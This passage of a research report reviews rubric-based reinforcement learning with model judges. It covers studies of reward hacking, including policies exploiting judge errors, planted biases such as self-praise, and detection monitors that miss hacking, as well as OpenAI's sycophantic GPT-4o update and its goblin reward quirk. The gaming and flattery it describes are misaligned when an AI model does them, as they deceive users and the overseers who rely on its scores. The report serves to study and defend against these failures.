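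HealthBench provides a separate check, with different rubrics and GPT-4.1 as the grader. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from about 0.23 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Training with the weak judge therefore led to lower quality, at least on HealthBench, but that policy kept about three quarters of its peak gain. Each setting had only one training run.

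The low exploitation rate under GPT-OSS-120B may also understate how much the policy exploited its grader. Measured against medical experts, the panel's members had macro-F1 scores between 0.797 and 0.809, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.802, so on this test the members graded about as well as the judge they were checking. If all four models make the same grading errors, a policy could exploit those errors without making the models disagree, and the exploitation rate would not include these cases.

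### Three kinds of grading failure

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge had credited a criterion and the whole panel had rejected it. GPT-5.4 described what had gone wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds, which were about equally common:

- **Partial credit for compound criteria (36.0%).** The criterion asks for several things and the judge accepts some of them. A reply to the headache patient might ask about a stiff neck but not about fever, and still get credit for asking about both.
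- **Treating implied content as stated (34.6%).** The reply says that some headaches are serious, and the judge credits it with telling the patient to seek urgent care.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The criterion requires advice to see a doctor the same day if the pain gets worse, and the judge accepts a general suggestion to talk to a doctor.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. The same tricks therefore worked on the stronger judge, but less often.

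The grading instructions already required judges to accept a criterion only if the answer met every part of it, so better instructions may not help much with compound criteria. Splitting these criteria into single requirements, as in PRBench, might help more, but it won't prevent the other two kinds of error, which can occur on even the simplest criterion.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

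In these cases the judge misapplied the rubric. A policy can also exploit a rubric that the judge applies correctly, if the rubric leaves something out. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to answers from the original Qwen model. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions. When it judged the answers as a whole, without rubrics, it preferred the original model on 78.4%.

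The panel also rated the answers on scales from 1 to 7. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. All three models on the panel agreed on the direction of the changes. The other three policies also lost to the original model when the panel judged without rubrics. The science policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B came closest, winning 37.6% of its comparisons.

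These results are the best evidence so far that training on a rubric can make answers worse even with a good judge. However, the test somewhat penalized long answers, and training had made the medical policy's answers 2.8 times as long. The panel's instructions were to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The score for factual correctness also depends on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four. If an answer with one error became 2.8 times as long and its claims stayed equally reliable, it would have about three errors, and its score would drop from 5 to 3.

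The lower correctness score therefore doesn't show that the policy had become more likely to get each claim wrong. Three false statements are still worse for a patient than one, and few patients want an answer nearly three times as long. But doctors didn't compare the answers, so the experiment shows that two ways of using the same three models give conflicting results, not which result doctors would agree with.

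### Criteria that reward including things

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics reward. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 questions. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require a claim to be true or something to be absent carried only 8.6%. This is understandable, because a rubric writer can list the points a good answer should make, but not every way an answer might be misleading, bloated or slightly wrong.

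If this explanation is right, a policy gets more reward by adding material than by leaving out errors. The trained policy changed in that direction, meeting 42.5% of the criteria for including things, up from 27.6%, while its success on the other criteria slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. As answers to the same question met more of the criteria for including things over training, they became longer and made more claims. The number of incorrect claims also rose as training went on.

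This evidence is only correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. Everything about the policy changed together during training. Perhaps the judge favored long answers, which met more criteria and also contained more errors. To test whether the rubric's weights are the cause, someone would have to train two policies on the same questions with the same judge, with one rubric giving much more weight to criteria about errors and padding. Gunjal and colleagues did something similar when they removed the pitfalls from their rubrics, and the HealthBench score didn't change. But 76.1% of HealthBench's weight rewards including things, so its score may not reflect the damage.

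Mahmoud and colleagues all work at Scale AI, and three of them also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*. The result is more credible because they report a weakness in their own method. But Scale AI sells expert-written rubrics, so it may benefit from a finding that rubrics written by language models did badly. The HealthBench figure suggests that doctors' rubrics have the same bias, though less strongly.

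### A bias planted on purpose

In ordinary training, nobody knows which of a judge's biases the policy has found, or when it found them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a bias themselves. Their training environment, CHERRL, computes the reward as

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b$$

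where $J_{\text{unbiased}}$ is an ordinary judge's rubric score and $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 if it doesn't. In the main runs, $\alpha$ was 0.5. The four features were certain words, phrases that bless the reader, praise of the answer itself, and a particular layout. The policy sees only the total, but the researchers record both parts.

They dated the start of hacking to the first step where both the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers containing the feature exceeded set thresholds. Since any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, the team tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

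They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs, but the starting dates varied widely:

| Dataset | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Hacking begins at step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
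| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio, measured over the first 60 steps before any hacking, is the odds that a successful answer contains the feature divided by the same odds for an unsuccessful answer. The policy found a bias sooner when the feature tended to accompany good answers. Wang and colleagues argue that training reinforces such a feature along with the good answers it appears in, so the feature is already common when the bonus starts to matter. Self-praise appeared mostly in poor answers and took far longer to spread. There were only six runs, but the pattern was the same on both datasets.

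In the two runs without hacking, the policy probably produced the feature too rarely for the bonus to reinforce it, just as a policy learns nothing from a problem it never solves.

Once hacking had begun, most of the features spread quickly, but the planted layout spread slowly. Qwen3-4B produced this layout only 66% of the time when asked to, compared with at least 95% for the other features. So the policy's limited ability may have protected the reward from exploitation. A more capable model could presumably exploit the grader in more ways.

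How much hacking lowered the score depended on the bias. On HealthBench, Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. With a bias toward certain words it scored 44.4, and with blessing phrases 43.2, so hacking removed most of the gain. With self-praise it fell to 36.1, well below its score before training.

Another model judge didn't always detect the exploit. The policy that had learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, while the policy trained without a bias scored 8.5, even though the self-praising policy followed instructions much less well. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge also gave higher scores for the same features. If so, a reference score from a second language model can miss hacking that works on both models.

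A planted bias is cruder than a natural one. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, an answer that scores 0.4 on the rubric and has the feature beats one that scores 0.8 without it, and real judges are rarely that far off. But the order of discovery stayed the same when the team reduced $\alpha$ to 0.3 or raised it to 1. Self-praise also occurs without a planted bias. Mahmoud and colleagues cite work by He and colleagues in which policies added wordy evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge.

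### When a cheap judge is good enough

Findings by Plesner and colleagues seem to contradict this. They trained Qwen3 models with up to 12 judges on HealthBench and PRBench, then had three frontier models grade the results. Policies trained with Gemma 4 26B, a small open model, scored on average 1.0 point below those trained with the best judge in each comparison. Always choosing the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy lowered scores by 2.7 points on average. Grading 1,000 HealthBench answers cost $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6.

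Some losses were larger than the averages. On the full HealthBench mix, the cheapest choice lost 6.2 points and achieved less than half of the available improvement. Plesner and colleagues also picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing how well its policies had done, so a developer couldn't have known in advance to choose it. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, which scored 0.33 on this mix before training.

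| Training judge | Accuracy against the frontier models | Policy's HealthBench score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Ministral 14B | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Mistral 4 small | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.49 | 0.34 |

LFM2 24B was right about half the time, and the policy learned almost nothing from it, as the simple model of random errors predicts for a judge that can't tell good answers from bad. A smaller policy, with 1.7 billion parameters, did much worse, and its answers shrank to about one token. Training also collapsed with Qwen3-8B as the judge, although the judge's accuracy looked acceptable, and the team couldn't find out why.

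GPT-4o-mini was not among the judges here, but both papers include GPT-OSS-120B, so their results can be roughly compared. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical data, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel 9 percentage points less often than GPT-OSS-120B did, and its policy finished 4 points lower on HealthBench. Here, Ministral 14B was 10 percentage points less accurate than GPT-OSS-120B and its policy finished 2 points lower, while Mistral 4 small was 17 percentage points less accurate and its policy finished 5 points lower. The two papers used different answers and different HealthBench questions, but the losses are about the same size. The papers differ mainly in whether they call a loss of this size small.

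The training runs also differed in length. Plesner and colleagues stopped their HealthBench runs after about 96,000 graded answers. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs used about a million, and the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as its judge peaked on HealthBench after roughly 400,000. In that experiment, the harm from the weak judge was still growing long after the point where Plesner and colleagues stopped. A weak judge may be good enough for a short run but not for a long one, which is a problem if the aim is to keep improving the policy for thousands of steps.

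The most important difference between the papers is their measure of success. Plesner and colleagues graded the trained policies with rubrics from the same benchmarks that had supplied the training rubrics. Their results therefore neither support nor contradict Mahmoud and colleagues' second finding, that answers can get worse while the rubric score rises. Plesner and colleagues didn't test for reward hacking, but they noticed that answers to the PRBench questions grew from around 2,000 tokens to 4,900, just under the limit of 5,000. In one finance run, the share of answers cut off at the limit rose from 9% to 96%. The extra length could be useful detail or padding, and a rubric that mostly rewards including things would credit both.

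The two papers are therefore compatible. Choosing one reasonably accurate judge over another makes little difference to rubric scores in a short training run, but high rubric scores don't guarantee good answers. Plesner is affiliated with both ETH Zurich and Handshake AI, which supplies AI developers with training data from human experts, and the other three members of the team work only for Handshake AI. The company could benefit from the finding about judges, because rubrics are more attractive to buy if grading with them is cheap.

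### Stopping early

If quality peaks and then declines, a developer can stop at the peak, but the training reward gives no sign of when that is. In all of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, it was highest at or near the final step. Checking regularly with a panel of frontier models works but is expensive, so the team devised a signal that needs no judge at all. They have the policy answer questions with the rubric in view, and then compute how likely the policy would have been to write the same answers without it:

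$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log \pi(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log \pi(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, rubric})\big]$$

$\pi$ is the policy's probability, averaged per token. $\Delta$ is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to answer as if it had seen the rubric. In every run, $\Delta$ had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the panel's score, and it peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. But in the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, stopping at the right moment raised the panel's score by less than 2%. The signal also can't detect flaws in the rubric, since it measures only how closely the policy's answers follow the rubric.

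In tests of this method, the panel gave the original model a score of 0.75 when the model received the medical rubric as instructions. No policy trained with GPT-4o-mini came close to that score without seeing the rubric. The original model could already meet most of the criteria, so much of what a model learns from rubric training may be how to guess which points the rubric will contain.

Wang and colleagues also tried using an AI agent to warn of hacking by reading the training logs and comparing early answers with late ones. The agent had access to the biased score but not to its two parts. In the six runs with hacking, its estimates of when the hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that looked at each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs, because a stock phrase looks harmless unless it is known to appear in most answers by then. Every run had a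 single planted bias, which is probably easier to recognize than a mixture of natural ones.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* tries to make the rubric harder to exploit by removing a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step before computing the reward. It removes the same criteria for all answers to a question so that their scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion should then no longer raise the reward every time.

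Yang, Guo and colleagues show that this leaves the average training signal unchanged, apart from its overall size, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. What it adds is noise, with variance

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where $f$ is the share of criteria dropped and $\delta_k$ is the difference between an answer's result on criterion $k$ and the group's average. Suppose an answer is ahead of the others by 5 points and $f$ is 0.5. If the lead comes from one criterion worth 5 points, the variance is 6.25. If it comes from five criteria worth 1 point each, the variance is 1.25. An answer that depends on a single trick therefore gets a much less reliable reward than an answer that is better in many ways.

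The table gives Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for Qwen3-8B, in percent.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science questions, the policy lost 16.4 points from its peak with half of the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Peak scores barely changed, so a developer who stopped at the peak would do far better than one who used dropout and kept training. The formula suggests this pattern, because noise averages out over many steps and a trick that earns points on average still spreads, but more slowly. Each setting had one run, and results for smaller models were mixed.

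Rubrics often contain near-duplicates, which makes randomly dropping criteria less effective. If a program drops each criterion independently with probability one half, it removes both of two criteria that reward the same thing only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raised Sonnet's score further at every model size.

*Rubric Dropout* also tested POW3R, a method from Tyagi and colleagues that gives more weight to criteria on which the current answers differ. Late in training, POW3R averaged 27.0% on the medical test, below the 28.2% of ordinary training, possibly because it concentrates the reward on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit. When Yazdani and colleagues compared POW3R with their own method, it earned slightly more rubric points than a plain weighted sum. Tyagi is also on the *Rubric Dropout* team, much of which works at Scale AI, so the unfavorable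 result did not come from a rival group.

### Repairing the rubric

Dropout doesn't add criteria that the rubric lacks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for omissions before training begins. One language model attacks the rubric by writing an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious flaw. One judge confirms that the answer gets full marks, and another confirms the flaw. A repair model then revises the rubric. The revision is accepted only if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria are still intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

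For the headache patient, the attacker might write a calm, complete reply that also recommends a dangerous dose of painkillers. The reply would get full marks under the original rubric, which has no criterion about safe doses. The repair would add that criterion.

The revised rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly and 74.0% for the method from *Chasing the Tail*. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible flaws instead of writing out a flawed answer. The number of criteria hardly grew, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

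The team then trained three small policies on 2,000 ordinary user requests. Training with the repaired rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons between methods. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 28.9% before training to 31.9% with rubrics from *Chasing the Tail* and 33.6% with the repaired ones. Some of the other leads were much smaller. GPT-4.1 judged all of these tests, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini had applied the rubrics in the accuracy tests, so the two may favor similar responses.

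Even the policies trained on unrepaired rubrics improved on AlpacaEval, which compares whole answers without a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found the opposite when they compared answers without the rubric. Rubric length may explain the difference. Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics had about 26 criteria per question, while those in *Rubric Armor* had four or five on one of the test sets. Having to cover 26 points strongly encourages long answers. The subject, the judges and the amount of training also differed, and no experiment has separated these possible causes.

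Yang, Zhang and colleagues say their evidence against reward hacking is indirect. They didn't track a reference score during training to see whether it still peaked and fell. Their attacker also makes only a few attempts at each rubric, whereas a policy in a long training run produces hundreds of thousands of answers and may find flaws that the attacker missed.

Updating the rubric during training could catch those flaws, because the revisions respond to what the policy has learned to do. OnlineRubrics and HarnessRL both work this way, and Mahmoud et al. list such updates among their next steps. He et al. chose an approach that requires less work, adding a fixed set of criteria that penalize known tricks. None of these methods has yet undergone the test that exposed the problem in medicine, in which judges compare the trained policy with the original model without seeing a rubric.

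## What developers report about their own systems

Most of the models trained in these experiments were small and used only in research. Developers' own reports cover much larger models that the public uses. These reports show that developers use rubrics and model judges in production training, and a few describe in detail how a reward went wrong. They are much weaker evidence of how much these rewards helped, because developers seldom retrain a large model without one of its rewards to measure the difference.

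### Kimi K2 grades its own answers

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI gives one of the fullest descriptions in the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. Moonshot trained it with reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, each with its own grader:

| Task | What grades the answer |
| --- | --- |
| Mathematics, science and logic puzzles | Known answers |
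| Programming and software repair | Tests |
| Complex instructions | A program for requirements such as length, and a judge for the rest |
| Staying faithful to the given material | A trained judge that looks for unsupported factual claims |
| Resisting harmful requests | A judge with a rubric for the task |
| Creative writing and open-ended questions | Kimi K2 itself, with rubrics |

Moonshot lists every row except the last under "verifiable rewards", but a language model does some or all of the grading in three of those rows. For complex instructions, Moonshot also added a check for answers that falsely state that an instruction was followed.

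Moonshot also used rubrics before reinforcement learning began. It generated tens of thousands of examples of agents using software tools and wrote a rubric for each task. A judge kept only the attempts that met the rubric, and the model learned to imitate those.

For open-ended tasks, the same model acts as both policy and judge:

1. Kimi K2 first learns to judge from public and in-house preference data.
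2. It writes several answers to a prompt.
3. Acting as the critic, it compares the answers in pairs against a set of rubrics and ranks them.
4. The ranking supplies the reward for updating the policy.
5. Throughout training, Moonshot also updates the critic using the policy's latest answers to tasks with exact checks.

The critic's rubrics come in three sets. The "core" rubrics call for a concise and relevant answer, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery. The "prescriptive" rubrics forbid opening with a compliment or explaining why the answer is good. Moonshot's data team wrote the remaining rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. The critic can weigh all of these against its own preferences, so the written rubrics don't fully determine its grades.

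Moonshot added the prescriptive rubrics to prevent reward hacking. The second targets the self-praise that He and colleagues observed. Moonshot doesn't report how often Kimi K2 praised itself, but the rule suggests that the problem isn't limited to small experimental models.

### From a ranking to an update

Moonshot doesn't use GRPO. For $K$ answers to one prompt, its algorithm minimizes

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(r_i-\bar r-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i)}\right)^2$$

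where $r_i$ is the reward for answer $y_i$, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, and $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are the answer's probabilities under the new and old policies. The term for an answer is zero when its new probability is the old one multiplied by $e^{(r_i-\bar r)/\tau}$. A larger $\tau$ therefore means a smaller change.

The update doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the policy hardly changes when all the rewards in a group are close together. But ranking the answers can still exaggerate small differences between them. Moonshot doesn't explain how it turns the critic's ranking into numbers. If the reward were the share of comparisons an answer won, four ranked answers would always get 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, however similar they were. With $\tau = 0.5$, the update's target would make the first answer 2.7 times as likely and the last one about a third as likely. If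 the four answers were equally good, the policy would be learning from the critic's noise.

The algorithm also sets a maximum number of tokens for each type of task, and it cuts off and penalizes answers that exceed it. Together with the core rubric on concise answers, this discourages the padding that Mahmoud and colleagues found. Their rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things, while Kimi K2's general rubrics mostly penalize unnecessary material.

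### What keeps the critic honest

A model that grades itself could reinforce its existing writing habits. Moonshot guards against this in the fifth step by continuing to train the critic on answers that a program has marked. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report*, this lets progress on checkable tasks improve the critic's judgement on subjective ones.

That may be too optimistic. Learning to spot wrong answers in mathematics could make the critic more careful in general, and it probably helps with factual errors in an essay. But it's hard to see how it would teach the critic to judge whether a reply to a frightened patient is too blunt. Training also helped Whitehouse and colleagues' larger J1 judge far more on checkable answers than on users' votes, which suggests a limit. Moonshot published no measurement of the critic's accuracy on open-ended tasks before and after these updates.

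Moonshot acknowledges that the rubrics may sometimes make the model sound more certain than it should, because they discourage hedging phrases such as "I might be wrong" and reward a single, decisive answer when the user asks for a recommendation. For the woman with the headache, the best reply may well include "I can't tell from what you've described", a kind of sentence this critic tends to mark down. Exact checks on mathematics wouldn't correct this, because the critic is applying its rubrics as intended.

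The finished model did well on open-ended tests. It had a win rate of 85.0% on the creative writing prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0, where a model judge compares answers. The next best model in Moonshot's comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had 72.8%, and DeepSeek-V3-0324 had 59.3%. A model judge may favor the same kinds of answers as the critic, but people also rated the model highly. In July 2025, it ranked fifth overall and first among open models on the comparison site LMSYS Arena, based on more than 3,000 blind votes.

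I would not read much about the self-critique reward into these results.

Kimi K2 also beat DeepSeek-V3-0324 on the 2024 AIME, by 69.6% to 59.4%, although the critic's rubrics played no direct part in that result. The two models differ in size, pre-training data and most of their later training, and any of these differences could also have improved the writing. Isolating the effect of the reward would require training Kimi K2 again without it, and Moonshot has published no such comparison.

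### DeepSeek drops its reward models

Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) extended reinforcement learning to text and images together, and DeepSeek changed how it rewards open-ended tasks. DeepSeek had used preference-trained reward models to train DeepSeek-R1 for helpfulness, but only briefly because it feared reward hacking. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a system without such models. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek now prepares training data with rubrics, and a language model that reasons in writing evaluates the policy's answers.

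As with Kimi K2, the policy model grades its own answers. DeepSeek also uses reinforcement learning to train the grading, so a single network learns to answer and to grade at the same time. The company had tested parts of this approach in DeepSeek-GRM and *DeepSeekMath-V2*.

DeepSeek claims that the new judge scores answers very robustly and needs only a small set of varied human annotations, because the model can apply its own reasoning to new tasks. DeepSeek's description includes no figures for either claim. A judge that reasons well should make fewer careless errors than a reward model that outputs a single number, but a judge that is also the policy shares all of the policy's false beliefs. The human annotations are therefore important despite their small number, because they are one of the few ways outside knowledge can enter the grading.

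The rest of the training process makes it even harder to trace an improvement to the judge. DeepSeek first uses GRPO to train separate specialist models, each with prompts and rewards for its own domain. It then combines them through *on-policy distillation*, in which the final model writes answers and learns to match the probabilities the specialists assign to each word. This stage replaced the mixed reinforcement learning DeepSeek used for the previous version. A judge's preferences can still influence the final model, but only through the specialists that learned them.

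### Who writes the human rubrics

Both companies still need people. Moonshot's data team wrote rubrics for the critic, and experts wrote complex prompts with matching rubrics for the instruction-following tasks. Neither company says in its account of its rewards how many rubrics people wrote or how much the writers were paid, so the cost can't be estimated from these reports.

Developers can also buy this kind of work from companies such as Scale AI, Handshake AI and Mercor. Mercor's fast growth depends on the biggest AI companies, according to the headline of a story in The Information based on company documents. If a few large developers account for most of the demand, changes in their training methods could quickly affect these suppliers.

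In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers worked about as well as rubrics written by physicians. So a developer with a limited budget might get more from paying experts to write good answers, or to check the trained model's answers, than from paying them to write rubrics.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI publishes less than Moonshot about how it trains its models, but it has described two failures in unusual detail. The first began on April 24, 2025, when the company started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning that it favored pleasing users over giving good advice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the problems as flattery, validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions.

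OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted mix of reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its written guidelines and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

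An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply to the headache patient 0.8 and a reply that simply confirms her fears 0.6, while the signal for user approval gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has 20% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, it scores lower, 0.68 to 0.72. Two changes that each moved 20 percentage points of the weight to approval would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would make training favor the reply that confirms her fears.

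OpenAI has not published the weights it gave the signals or said what the primary signal was. The new signal came from people, not from a judge or a rubric, so the episode isn't evidence against model judges in particular. It shows that users' approval is also a proxy reward, and that a policy can learn to raise it in ways the developer didn't want.

Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But one measure in that trial was the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that had become a training reward. The trial therefore gave a poor reference score, because a model trained to win approval would do well on it.

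None of the evaluations that OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, though their concerns were mostly about tone and style. OpenAI went with the favorable numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the later account, it also said it would add sycophancy evaluations and would block a launch over behavior problems even when user trials looked good.

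The developer could roll back the change quickly because it was sudden and users noticed it within days. A tendency that grows slowly over several versions is harder to catch.

### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that one reward signal led the company's models to mention goblins and gremlins in metaphors more and more often. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. These increases didn't seem alarming at the time. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again.

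The first clue was that the word "goblin" appeared mostly in responses from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it.

The instructions could have explained that difference by themselves, so OpenAI looked at the training data. It compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with goblins or gremlins higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that goblins came up more often in tasks with high scores. The percentage doesn't show how much higher those scores were.

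Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as creature words became more common in answers with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without them. OpenAI also found many examples in the data used to train GPT-5.5 by imitation, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Earlier models had probably written some of the examples, so a habit that a reward had created in one model could pass to the next without the reward.

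OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and that model mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. For the coding tool Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction to avoid mentioning goblins.

OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward came from a judge with a rubric, a trained reward model or something else. The case still closely resembles the word bias that Wang and colleagues planted. Both were hard to notice because a single instance, such as one "little goblin" in an answer, is harmless, and the pattern appears only across many answers.

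The word "goblin" is also easy to search for once someone suspects a problem. If a reward had slightly favored replies that reassure patients, searching for a single word would not have revealed it.

### The "universal verifier"

In the summer of 2025, reports in The Information suggested that OpenAI had found a more general solution. There, Palazzolo and Woo's *Inside OpenAI's Rocky Path to GPT-5* described slowing progress and researchers' hopes that reinforcement learning would overcome it. The Decoder's summary of that reporting, *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, describes a "universal verifier" that automatically rates the quality of a model's answers, even on subjective tasks such as creative writing. OpenAI reportedly also used it for the experimental model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

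Such a system would be a judge in this report's terms, since creative writing has no exact check. Press accounts describe a language model that grades another model's answers and looks up sources to check them. Access to sources would give the judge information that the policy lacks, and without such information training would stall. The olympiad result is plausible too, because *DeepSeekMath-V2* later reached a similar level with a trained judge of proofs. But success with proofs would not show that the same judge can tell a good short story from a mediocre one.

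OpenAI's own statements are much more general. In its system cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI states that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. It confirms in its account of the GPT-4o episode that it rewards subjective qualities such as helpfulness, and its researchers tested ARGO on reward models that had learned from users' and experts' preferences. The Decoder also reports that Jerry Tworek, a researcher at OpenAI, suggested the reinforcement learning system could become the basis for artificial general intelligence, but this prediction doesn't describe how the system grades answers. These statements fit the press reports, but they would fit a collection of separate graders just as well, and in the GPT-4o account OpenAI describes a mixture of signals whose balance it had to adjust.

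## How gains on judgement tasks compare with gains in mathematics

DeepSeek-R1-Zero gained 62 points on the AIME and kept improving for thousands of training steps on problems whose answers a program can check. Public benchmarks measure the best systems' progress on judgement tasks, but developers rarely say which part of the training produced it. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of a reward, but most use much smaller models.

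### Scores of the best systems

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, is the most direct measure of professional work. It covers 44 occupations. For each task, an experienced professional has produced a piece of work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and a model produces its own from the same instructions. Other professionals in that occupation compare the two without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties, so a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%, for example 55% if a tenth of the comparisons were ties.

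The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients paid for, and people judge whether a client would have accepted the agent's work. Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI* reports that agents can automate about 2.5% of these projects.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from Meta, tested writing by having models continue a story from where it breaks off. A judge scored the continuations on a scale where the original author's text gets 10.

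| Measure | Date | System | Score | Graded by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | May 2025 | o3 | 60% | Model judge with physicians' rubrics |
| HealthBench | August 2025 | GPT-5 | 67.2% | Model judge with physicians' rubrics |
| GDPval | September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | Professionals |
| GDPval | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | Professionals |
| GDPval | March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | Professionals |
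| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 | Best agent | 2.5% | People |
| Meta's story test | 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9 | Model judge with learned rubrics |
| Meta's story test | 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 6.8 | Model judge with learned rubrics |
| Meta's story test | 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.9 | Model judge with learned rubrics |

The gains on GDPval come closest to those in mathematics. Its best human-graded score rose by 35 points in six months. That is fast even compared with FrontierMath Tier 4, where the best score rose from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months. OpenAI runs GDPval and reports its own models' results, but it ranked a competitor's model first at launch, which makes the benchmark more credible.

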